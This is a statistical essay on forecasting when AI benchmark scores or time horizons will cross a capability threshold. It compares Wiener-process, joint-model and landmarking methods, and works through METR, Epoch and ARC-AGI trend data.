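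Crowder and Lane applied this to 42 electrical components whose resistance fell with every pulse as carbon built up. On a logarithmic scale the paths were nearly straight, and their levels and slopes looked normally distributed and independent, so the formula used above for the worked series applied. They wanted to show with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of components would survive 100 pulses. They needed about 25 components, each tested for 200 pulses, when they used the measured paths, compared with about 600 components and no failures if they had counted only failures and survivals. Lu, Meeker and Escobar (1996), in *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods*, also found that measurements of wear gave more precise estimates than failure times alone, except in extreme cases.

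An AI forecaster gets the same benefit, since scores are informative long before any system crosses the threshold. But a factory can test dozens of nearly identical units, and can run them hot to make them age faster. Even then, extrapolating far ahead is risky. Meeker and colleagues analysed simulated data, modelled on a real product, for 34 circuits run for about six months at high temperatures. They estimated that 14% of such circuits would fail within 15 years of normal use, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 64%. The engineers had a chemical theory to justify the shape of the curve, and AI forecasters have no such theory.

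### When progress wanders

A line with an uncertain slope still assumes that progress is perfectly steady at some unknown rate. Real progress could speed up one month and stall the next. A Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, allows for this:

score after w months = level + μw + σB(w)

The drift μ is the average gain per month. B(w) is normal with mean zero and variance w, and its changes in separate months are independent. Measurement error stays the same size at every forecast horizon, but the random variation σB(w) accumulates. With σ at 0.15, σB(w) has a standard deviation of 0.15 points after one month and 0.52 after twelve.

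The first moment at which such a process reaches a fixed level is its first-passage time, or first hitting time. If the drift is towards the threshold, this time has an inverse-Gaussian distribution, as Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, explain. One early use was to model the length of strikes, with the process representing the distance between management and workers. For a gap g between the present score and the threshold, the formula is

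Pr(T ≤ 12 + w) = Φ((μw − g) / (σ√w)) + exp(2μg/σ²) × Φ(−(μw + g) / (σ√w))

The first term is the chance that the score is above the threshold at the end of the window. The second is the chance that the score reached the threshold earlier but is below it at the end. For the worked series, with g = 2.57, μ = 0.21 and σ = 0.15, the two terms at month 24 are 46% and 4%. The crossing time has a mean of 12.2 months from the landmark and a standard deviation of 2.5 months.

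A forecaster can model the score's random wandering together with uncertainty about its level and slope. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) does this for products that differ in their starting condition and rate of wear.

| Model | By month 20 | By month 22 | By month 24 | By month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain line, no wandering | 0.6% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
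| Known level and drift, wandering | 2% | 19% | 50% | 98% |
| Uncertain level and drift, wandering | 6% | 25% | 50% | 91% |

Adding the wandering to the uncertain line hardly changes the middle of the forecast, but it makes a crossing by month 20 ten times as likely and raises the chance of no crossing by month 30 from 5% to 9%. The higher chance of an early crossing matters most to a developer that needs lead time.

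Clark and colleagues accept that random-process models capture uncertainty better than fitted curves, whose intervals can be too narrow when deviations are large. They still recommend fitted curves in most cases, because fitted curves handle bent trends and outside variables more easily, and a wrong average trend biases random-process models too. The choice is harder for AI scores because the series are too short to separate test noise from a lasting change in progress. Running both models and reporting the gap between their results seems safer than choosing one.

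The Wiener process also lets capability fall, which doesn't suit a series of record scores. A gamma process permits only increases, so a path that has crossed the threshold can't fall back below it. If the drift changes once the score passes some level, as it might if capable systems sped up their own development, the distribution of the crossing time becomes harder to calculate. *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts* (2012) covers such processes, and simulation is an alternative.

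### Hidden processes and other clocks

Threshold regression, which Lee and Whitmore review, lets the starting level and the drift depend on features of each unit. In most medical uses the process is hidden. For example, a patient dies when their health, which is not observed directly, declines to zero. Researchers can add a visible marker that moves with the hidden process, as one study of patients with AIDS did with the CD4 count.

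A developer's declaration could also be modeled this way, with dangerous capability as the hidden process, the benchmark score as the marker, and the declaration coming when the hidden process reaches its limit. However, we can learn little about such a process from event dates alone. A gap of 2.57 points closing at 0.21 points a month and a gap of 5.14 points closing at 0.42 both take 12.2 months to close on average, so only the spread of the dates can distinguish them. This difficulty largely disappears when the threshold is on the score itself, because the scores show both the gap and the pace.

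Forecasters can also measure change against something other than calendar time. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* describes "running time", such as a car's mileage or a worker's exposure to diesel fumes, against which decline may be steadier. For AI, the natural candidate is computing power. If scores rose steadily with each doubling of training computation, the forecaster could extrapolate on that scale, but would also have to forecast the computation.

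### Paths that never cross

Some paths never reach the threshold, such as a falling line that starts below it or a curve that levels off below it, and their crossing time is infinite. In the worked example, the chance of a slope at or below zero is less than one in ten million, so an eventual crossing is practically certain under the straight-line model. If the slope's standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.04, the chance of such a slope would be 8%.

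A Wiener process that drifts away from the threshold can still reach it. Lee and Whitmore give the probability that it ever does as exp(−2g|μ|/σ²). If the worked series began losing 0.01 points a month, with σ still at 0.15, it would have a 10% chance of ever closing its 2.57-point gap. With no drift, a crossing is certain eventually, but the average wait is infinite. Other models assume that a fraction of units can never cross. If a forecast includes any chance of never crossing, the mean crossing date is infinite and useless as a summary, but the probability of crossing within a given window is still well defined.

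## What a wrong growth curve does to each method

The scores in the worked series lie exactly on the curve

score = 0.15t + 0.005t²

The system's score rises by 0.15 points a month at the start, and that rate increases by 0.01 each month. The score reaches the threshold of 5 at month 20. A straight line fitted to the first five scores reaches 5 at month 24.2. A developer that relied on the line and needed six months to install security measures would start work at month 18 and finish four months too late.

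### Estimating the score now and projecting it forward

Forecasters use a growth curve first to estimate the system's current level and pace from past scores, and then to extend that estimate into the future. The table shows how much each step contributes to the error at month 12.

| Forecast made at month 12 | Level | Pace (points a month) | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all five scores | 2.43 | 0.21 | Month 24.2 |
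| Line through the last two scores | 2.52 | 0.255 | Month 21.7 |
| True level and pace, then a straight line | 2.52 | 0.27 | Month 21.2 |
| True curve | 2.52 | 0.27 and rising | Month 20 |

The line through all five scores predicts the crossing 4.2 months late. About three of those months come from errors in its estimates of the system's score and rate of improvement at month 12, and only 1.2 come from assuming that the rate stays constant afterwards.

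However, the projection error quadruples each time the window doubles. A forecaster who knew the true level and pace at month 12 and drew a straight line from there would be 0.045 points too low after three months, 0.18 after six and 0.72 after twelve.

A joint model uses one growth curve both to estimate the score at the landmark s and to project scores through the forecast window. Two-stage landmarking fits a curve only to the scores up to s, then uses other series to estimate what tends to happen next. A wrong curve can still distort the estimate of the score at s, but landmarking doesn't extend that curve through the window.

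### Using all the scores or only the recent ones

The line through the last two scores does better here because it leaves out the system's slower early progress. But the worked series has no noise. Suppose each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The table shows how well a straight line would then estimate the true pace of 0.27 at month 12. Bias is the average error. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

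| Scores used | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0.255 | −0.015 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| Last three | 0.240 | −0.030 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Last four | 0.225 | −0.045 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| All five | 0.210 | −0.060 | 0.021 | 0.064 |

Using fewer scores reduces the bias but makes the forecast noisier. At this noise level, four scores give the smallest typical error and two give the largest. Using just the last two scores is better than using all five only if the noise is below about 0.13 points. With noise of half a point, which roughly matches METR's uncertainty, using all five is best.

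Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction moves the two-score forecast to month 19 or month 27. That range includes the true date but is too wide to plan around. For the five-score forecast, a change of one standard error gives month 23 or month 26. This narrower range looks precise but misses the true date, because an ordinary standard error assumes that the line is the right shape.

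Fitting the right shape would remove the bias, but five noisy scores contain little information about a bend. If the forecaster added a squared term, its estimated coefficient would average 0.005, the true value, but with a standard error of 0.006, so the forecaster couldn't tell the bend from a straight line. The estimated pace at month 12 would have a standard error of 0.074, larger than the typical error of the straight line through all five scores. For the score at month 20, the correct curve would have a typical error of 1.1 points, compared with 0.94 for the straight line. But nearly all of the line's errors would make the crossing look too late.

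### What a joint model does with the wrong line

The joint model gave a 76% chance of a declaration by month 24, on the assumption that the straight line was right. With the true curve and the same baseline hazard and α, the total hazard between months 12 and 24 is 5.4 instead of 1.43, and the chance of a declaration is over 99%. The error is smaller over the first six months, when the straight line gives 23% and the true curve gives 35%.

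A real analysis would estimate the baseline hazard and α from data on other developers, and these estimates could offset some of the error. If every developer's score bent upwards in the same way, the fitted baseline hazard would rise in the later months to account for the extra declarations. In the worked example, it would have to be 3.75 times as high over the whole window to offset the error fully. But a forecaster who measures time in calendar months can't estimate such a rise, because there is no data yet from the months ahead.

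When the event is the score crossing the threshold, the model has no baseline hazard that could compensate for a wrong growth curve. The straight-line model with an uncertain level and slope gave a 0.6% chance of a crossing by month 20, the month the system actually crossed.

A wrong curve also produces errors in the score levels used to fit a joint model. Suppose an older developer's scores followed the same path as the worked series and its record runs to month 24. A straight line fitted to all nine of its quarterly scores gives a level of 2.82 at month 12, which is 0.30 points too high. A line fitted to only the first five gives 2.43, which is 0.09 points too low. A joint model would estimate how the hazard depends on the score from lines that are too high at month 12, then apply that estimate to a new series whose line is too low there. The mixed model would pull the new line towards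 the older ones, which would reduce the mismatch but generally not remove it.

This kind of error is easy to miss. *Goodness-of-Fit Checks for Joint Models* (Rizopoulos, Taylor and Kardys, 2026) points out that the existing criteria for comparing joint models don't show whether a model fits the data adequately or which part of it may be wrong.

### Why landmarking can tolerate the same line

Suppose several older developers' scores also followed curves of the form at + 0.005t², with a different starting pace, a, for each developer. At month 12, a forecaster fits a straight line to each developer's first five scores. The table compares when that line reaches 5 with when the developer's score actually did.

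| Starting pace | Slope of the line at month 12 | Crossing according to the line | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.14 | Month 36.4 | Month 24.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | Month 31.8 | Month 23.2 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | Month 28.3 | Month 21.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | Month 24.2 | Month 20.0 |
| 0.18 | 0.24 | Month 21.2 | Month 18.4 |

Every line gives the wrong crossing date, and the slowest developer's is off by almost a year. A landmark regression uses the slopes instead of the dates in the third column. It relates each slope to whether the developer crossed by month 24, and developers with a fitted slope above about 0.15 did. The worked series has a fitted slope of 0.21, so the regression would give it a very high chance of crossing. Extending its line would put the crossing just after month 24, because crossing by then requires a slope of at least 0.212.

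The regression corrects the error because the error is the same for every series. Each line ends at month 12, uses tests at the same intervals and understates the pace by 0.06, so a slope of 0.21 corresponds to the same actual pace for an old developer as for the new one. The correction depends on fitting the lines only to scores up to the landmark. If the analyst also used later scores, the older series' lines would have different errors from the new one's, as in the joint model.

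Landmarking also can't recover information that the summary has thrown away. Compare the worked series with a second series that follows the curve

score = −0.18 + 0.27t − 0.005t²

Its first five scores give exactly the same straight line, with a slope of 0.21 and a level of 2.43 at month 12. But this series is slowing down, and it peaks at about 3.5 in month 27 without ever reaching 5. A landmark regression that uses only the fitted line must give both series the same probability. If half of the past series with such a line sped up and half slowed down, it would give about 50%, which is right for the group as a whole but of little help in forecasting either series.

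### What the simulations found

Statisticians have tested the two methods on artificial patients, because they then know each patient's true probability of an event. Ferrer and colleagues ran the most direct test of a wrong curve. They used a joint model to generate 500 samples of 1,000 patients, based on men treated for prostate cancer. They fitted both methods to each sample and forecast recurrences for a separate group of 500 patients, over windows of 1.5 and 3 years starting at landmarks one, three, five and eight years after treatment. They measured error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability.

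| What the fitted models got wrong | Joint model compared with two-stage landmarking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Joint model better at every landmark and window |
| They left out the effect of the marker's slope on risk | Both much worse, with the joint model still ahead |
| They assumed that the marker's effect on risk stayed constant, but it changed over time | About equal |
| They fitted a straight line to a path with slight fluctuations | Joint model's lead almost gone |
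| They fitted a straight line to a path with two phases | Landmarking much better at years 1, 3 and 5, about equal at year 8 |

The two-phase path resembles that of prostate-specific antigen after radiotherapy, when the level in a man's blood usually drops and, in some men, later climbs steadily. The joint model assumed a single straight line over the whole follow-up. The landmark model assumed one only up to the landmark, which was closer to the truth in the early years, though still far from right. By year 8, the landmark model was also fitting one line to a long record containing both phases, and it no longer had an advantage in squared error. It was still much better than the joint model at identifying which patients were at higher risk.

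Ferrer and colleagues deliberately made this error severe to show its effect clearly. The case with slight fluctuations is more worrying for anyone choosing a joint model, because analysts usually consider an error of that size acceptable. A joint model normally gains precision by assuming a curve for the whole follow-up, but in this case a small error in the curve cancelled most of that gain.

Leaving out the slope tests a different mistake, in which the models have the right path for the marker but the wrong link between the marker and the risk. At year 1 with a three-year window, the joint model's squared error rose from 0.323 to 1.114 thousandths, which means the typical error in a patient's probability rose from 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. Landmarking lost just as much accuracy, because it also left out the slope and no later step could restore it.

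An older comparison is more favourable to joint models. Rizopoulos and colleagues generated 200 data sets of 300 patients, each with up to ten measurements over 19 years. In each data set, they set aside ten patients and compared each method's forecasts for them with their true survival probabilities. The joint models did better than landmarking except when risk depended on the accumulated area under the marker's path, in which case the two were about equal.

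But these joint models had the correct type of curve, and the landmark models used each patient's last reading or other simple summaries of the raw readings. Those readings were so noisy that, at the first visit, measurement error accounted for about nine tenths of the variation between patients in the same treatment group. Some of the joint models' advantage may have come from filtering out much of this noise, which two-stage landmarking can also do. The comparison didn't include two-stage landmarking.

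According to Ferrer and colleagues, the version that Rizopoulos and colleagues published in 2017 also included a small simulation with a wrong path for the marker as well as a wrong link, and joint models still performed better than landmarking. So a wrong curve doesn't always make landmarking the better choice.

One scenario in *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* tests a joint model with the right growth curve but the wrong hazard. Each patient's marker rose or fell in a straight line, as the model assumed. The hazard depended on the square of the marker, with an effect that grew over time, but the model assumed that it depended on the marker itself. The researchers generated 500 data sets of 1,000 patients, used half the patients in each to fit the models and forecast five-year survival for the other half.

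With this wrong link, both the joint model and the ordinary landmark Cox model became less accurate at later landmarks, and the joint model's accuracy fell most. Landmarking with random forests, which don't need a formula for the link, did better than both at every landmark except the earliest. But on real data from 256 patients with replacement heart valves, the simple joint model did better than the forests. The researchers suggest that the real relationships may have been too simple, or the sample too small, for the forests to show an advantage.

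*Joint model robustness compared with the time-varying covariate Cox model* includes a scenario much closer to the worked series. In two of its nine scenarios, the marker's average path is quadratic, departing slightly from a straight line in one and grossly in the other. The study examines the estimated association between marker and event (α in the joint model), not forecast accuracy. But a wrong path or baseline hazard can severely bias that estimate, and forecasts of a declaration are sensitive to α.

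### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different errors. Putter and van Houwelingen, summarizing earlier simulations, describe joint models as fairly robust to modest errors in the link and modest changes in the marker's effect over time, but "quite sensitive" to a wrong path. Ferrer and colleagues also found a large loss from a wrong link, but their error was more than modest because they had left out a slope with a strong effect on risk.

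How much each mistake matters for an AI forecast depends on the event. A forecast of a developer's declaration needs both a curve and a link, so a mistake in either can ruin it. A forecast of the score crossing a threshold depends only on the curve, so the results on wrong links don't apply to it. Joint models did worst when the curve was wrong.

In most of these studies, the artificial data came from a joint model, which puts landmarking at a disadvantage. *A comparison of two approaches to dynamic prediction* removed that disadvantage, and neither method always won. Joint models' wins in the other studies are therefore partly a result of the design. Landmarking's win with the two-phase path is stronger evidence, because the data there also came from a joint model.

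A wrong growth curve poses some risk to two-stage landmarking but none to the version that carries forward the last reading. Comparing joint modelling with only one version therefore can't settle how it compares with landmarking in general.

Ferrer and colleagues also excluded samples in which a model failed to produce usable estimates. With the two-phase path, they kept all 500 samples at year 1 but only 357 at year 8. When the marker's effect changed over time, they kept only 188 at year 8. They attribute most of the failures across the study to landmarking, which had too few remaining patients and events. The results at late landmarks therefore exclude many of landmarking's worst cases, in which it gave no forecast.

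### When landmarking loses its advantage

In the studies by Rizopoulos, Ferrer and their colleagues, and in the random-forest study, the new patients came from the same process as the earlier ones. Landmarking could learn what follows a bend in the marker's curve from earlier patients because later patients' markers bent in the same way. None of these simulations tests what happens if the process changes after the models are fitted.

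Suppose the older AI developers' scores had risen in straight lines. A landmark regression fitted to their outcomes would give a series with a slope of 0.21 and a gap of 2.57 about an even chance of crossing within a year. The worked series would get that forecast, but it crosses after eight months because its pace keeps rising. Landmarking would therefore make the same error as a straight-line forecast.

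A sudden change that affects every developer is worse. If a new training technique doubled everyone's pace from month 14, a system on the straight line would cross at month 19 instead of month 24. A forecast made at month 12 from the scores alone would miss this, however many past series it used. More data from before the change would only narrow the forecast's uncertainty range. Changes of pace have occurred in real AI scores.

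Landmarking can also be slow to recover. The first 12-month window that starts after the change isn't complete until month 26. Survival methods could use part of that window sooner, but most of the rows in the regression would still come from the slower period. A line through the last two or three scores would start to reflect the new pace within a few months.

Landmarking is also limited by the number of past series. If five earlier series had the same summary as the new one and all five crossed, the estimate would be 100%, but the 95% interval would extend down to 48%. The joint model's assumed curve reduces this kind of uncertainty but may bias the estimate, and whether the bias outweighs the reduction depends on how wrong the curve is.

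Suppose the true probability of a crossing is 80%, and landmarking estimates it as the share of comparable past series that crossed. The table shows how many independent past series landmarking would need to match a joint model that is off by a fixed number of percentage points.

| Joint model's error | Past series needed for landmarking to match it |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 16 |
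| 5 points | 64 |

These numbers are only a guide, because a regression can also use less similar series. Judging by them, landmarking with AI developers would probably beat a joint model only if the joint model's curve were badly wrong. Ten correlated developers may be equivalent to fewer than two independent series, which is too few even for the first row. The simulations that favour landmarking had 1,000 patients in each sample.

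The shortage also gets worse with time, because the risk set shrinks, as *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* notes. By the time a slow developer nears the threshold, most of the developers that could show what happens next may have left the risk set.

The window can also be longer than the follow-up in the older series. If those series have only six months of follow-up after a comparable landmark, the forecaster can use them to estimate how often a gap of 2.5 points closes in six months, but not in twelve. The forecaster could assume that the hazard stays the same in the second half of the window, but it should rise for a score that is climbing towards a threshold.

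Even with enough follow-up, long windows are harder to forecast. According to *Two-Stage Modeling for Dynamic Survival Prediction from Longitudinal Data*, landmarking typically becomes less accurate as the forecast extends further ahead. The paper proposes forecasting the next few laboratory measurements first, then predicting the outcome over the shorter period that remains. This improved predictions for hospital patients. In AI forecasting, this would mean predicting the scores for the next six months and then applying a six-month landmark model. Predicting the scores would need a growth curve, which would reintroduce the risk of error from a wrong curve that landmarking had avoided.

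A record series has no comparable series, so forecasters can't use earlier outcomes to discover that the line through the first five scores predicts the crossing four months too late.

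## How growth curves fitted to AI scores have fared

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of AI scores that uses landmarking or a joint model. Recent studies still test both methods on patients. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* (2026) includes a case study of people with AIDS. Landmarking usually ranked those patients by risk better than joint models that sort patients into groups with different trajectories, and its predicted probabilities matched the outcomes much more closely. That result may not carry over to AI developers, because there are far fewer of them and they are far more alike.

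A joint model would need a growth curve, and so would any forecast for a single record series. Forecasters have fitted such curves to AI scores for years, and the target dates of many of their forecasts have now passed.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two fitted an S-curve directly to the scores, using either release date or training computation. The other four fitted a straight line from date or computation to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The measure was either an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or the single number that best summarises a model's results on other benchmarks.

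They tested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from date | Starting from computation |
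|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the summary of other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the summary of other benchmarks as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. One likely reason is that general ability rose in a nearly straight line over time, whereas scores on a single benchmark level off near the maximum. But the tests covered few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

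They then made longer forecasts by predicting Elo rating from date, then score from Elo rating. The "best setup" forecasts use the highest published results, and the "simple setup" forecasts use the researchers' own basic software for running the models.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Date of reaching the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
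| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level, around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The target dates assume the best setup, except for RE-Bench, which had only simple-setup data.

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If that counts as the January 2026 result, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% was six points too high. That error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest, even though the forecast was made almost a year ahead. They had expected that any error would make the forecast too low, because their curve did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

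A six-point error in a forecast score looks bigger when converted to a date. According to a comment under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. If the log-odds of the best score kept rising at that pace, the score would take about three and a half months to go from 81% to 87%.

The software used to run the model changed the forecast dates more than a miss of that size would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public software. Using the simple software instead of the best moved the forecast date for reaching 90% from March 2026 to January 2028.

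The intervals for the target dates are also too wide to plan around, and the one for RE-Bench covers nearly eight years. All of them have a longer tail on the late side, as the crossing times in the worked series did.

### Which curve fits best

Past scores are often not enough to choose a family of curves. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record score on each of five benchmarks. The last two are both S-curves, but the two halves of a logistic curve mirror each other, while a Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly than it left its floor.

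Krakauer compared the curves by AIC, a measure that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter. Lower is better, and a difference of less than about two gives little reason to prefer one curve over another.

| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Estimated ceiling of the best S-curve, if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
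| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | – |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | – |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

None of the three curves, a straight line and two kinds of S-curve, does best overall. They are practically tied on MMLU and GSM8K, and the margins on HumanEval are small. The straight line is clearly better on MATH. Both S-curves are clearly better than the line on GPQA Diamond, though the results there don't distinguish between the two.

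Even the clear results rest on very few data points. Each S-curve has four parameters, and MMLU has only seven record scores. The standard small-sample correction to AIC would penalise those parameters enough to rank the straight line first on MMLU.

Curves that fit equally well can give opposite forecasts. If a developer had set a threshold of 95% on MMLU, the logistic curve would never cross it, because its ceiling is 94%. The straight line would cross it and continue past 100%, which is impossible. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval also has an impossible ceiling, a sign that the scores had not yet slowed enough to show where they would level off.

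METR had the same difficulty with time horizons, which have no natural maximum. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the scores can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

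The exponential was a reasonable choice in March 2025, but its growth rate still had to be estimated, and METR's estimate has changed a lot since then.

### One threshold, several doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The new estimates of the doubling time depended heavily on which years were included.

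Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) on the new tasks, close to the worked series at month 12. A 32-hour threshold is 2.6 doublings above that. Every forecast in the table starts from this 5.3-hour horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | 32 hours reached | Doubling time, new tasks | 32 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | April 2027 | 196 days | April 2027 |
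| Since 2023 | 165 days | January 2027 | 131 days | October 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | September 2026 | 89 days | July 2026 |

These curves are all exponential, but the dates span nine months. The two figures for the whole period match partly because both use the old horizons for models from before 2023, which METR did not remeasure.

The drop from 165 days to 131 came mostly from remeasuring models that had been tested before. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4, at the start of the trend, fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5, at the end, rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

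The reading for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. With an 89-day doubling time, that range would put the crossing anywhere between late March and the end of September 2026.

By November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had crossed 32 hours, so the forecasts of January and April 2027 were too late. Faisal reports that the update by Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. Each of the other three forecasts could be right, because nobody can date the crossing precisely. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a published horizon.

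Some doublings should be easier than others, but this does not seem to explain the faster growth. Doublings should come easily between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that Fithian found to be nearly flat. Leading models crossed most of that range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doublings over that period took 174 days on average. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, they should have been harder but took only about 113 days each. These figures compare single models, and their horizon estimates have wide intervals.

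Other corrections change the forecast date less. METR (2026) estimates that allowing for noise in the human completion times could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. With an 89-day doubling time, the 30% reduction would delay the forecast crossing by about six weeks, and the increase would bring it forward by five to seven weeks. Choosing 2019 instead of 2024 as the starting year delays the forecast crossing by nine months.

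### A forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, two weeks before METR published the new doubling times, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast started from the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. If that horizon kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster.

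The top of the range, 40 hours, allowed for only a modest speed-up. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, and Opus 4.5 was released a little over 13 months before the end of 2026, so reaching 40 hours by then required one doubling every 134 days. Cotra had treated that pace as fairly unlikely, but within two weeks METR's new central estimate for models since 2023 was one doubling every 131 days.

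Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The test had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. In March, Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

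The table extends the 5.3-hour reading for Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 22 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 45 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 124 hours |

If the working week reported in November means 40 hours, it is closest to the middle row. It is also at the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess, although newer models could raise the figure before the year ends. The January forecast relied too much on the long-run pace. The March forecast may have relied too much on the latest result, whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

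### How far back to start the trend

The start date matters just as much for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next table uses approximate scores that Anterola and colleagues collected for Anthropic's version of the index. Each row is based on a line from an earlier model through Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026, to an invented threshold of 175.

| Line starts at | Score | Points a year | Time from 161 to 175 |
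|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 122 | 18.6 | 9.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 138 | 20.6 | 8.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 145 | 43.6 | 3.9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 152 | 53.9 | 3.1 months |

Moving the line's start from February to November 2025 more than halves the wait. As in the worked series, the shorter lines are more sensitive to errors in the scores. If Opus 4.6's score were one point higher, its line would rise by 47.9 points a year instead of 53.9. A one-point change in Claude 3 Opus's score would change its line's slope by about half a point a year.

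METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled also depends on the date used to separate earlier from later progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

The same points can support different explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways, including with only public models and with one model family at a time. dprkay expected to find a large one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by moderately faster progress. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well.

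The difference is substantial for a forecaster. Anterola and colleagues used a baseline of 16.4 points a year for the pace before the jump. If Mythos was a one-off jump and that pace then resumed, getting from 161 to 175 would take ten months. If the slope also became 1.63 times as steep, it would take just over six. If the pace since Opus 4.5 continued, it would take less than four. Scores from a few more models would help to distinguish these possibilities, but a developer may have to decide before those models appear.

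### Jumps

Some scores have risen too abruptly for any curve fitted beforehand to predict. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

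Capability may not have jumped as the score did. On an S-curve, steady progress barely changes the score at first and then raises it quickly. Going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months is a gain of about 5.5 in log-odds, or 0.68 a month. At that constant rate, the score would have been 13% after four months and 38% after six.

But nobody could have estimated the rate in March. Scores of 0.5% and 0.005% are both nearly zero, but they are 4.6 apart in log-odds, or almost seven months of progress at 0.68 a month. Ho and colleagues noticed a related problem when estimating benchmark difficulty. New benchmarks have few good scores, so most of their data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, and the method probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would tend to predict crossings too late.

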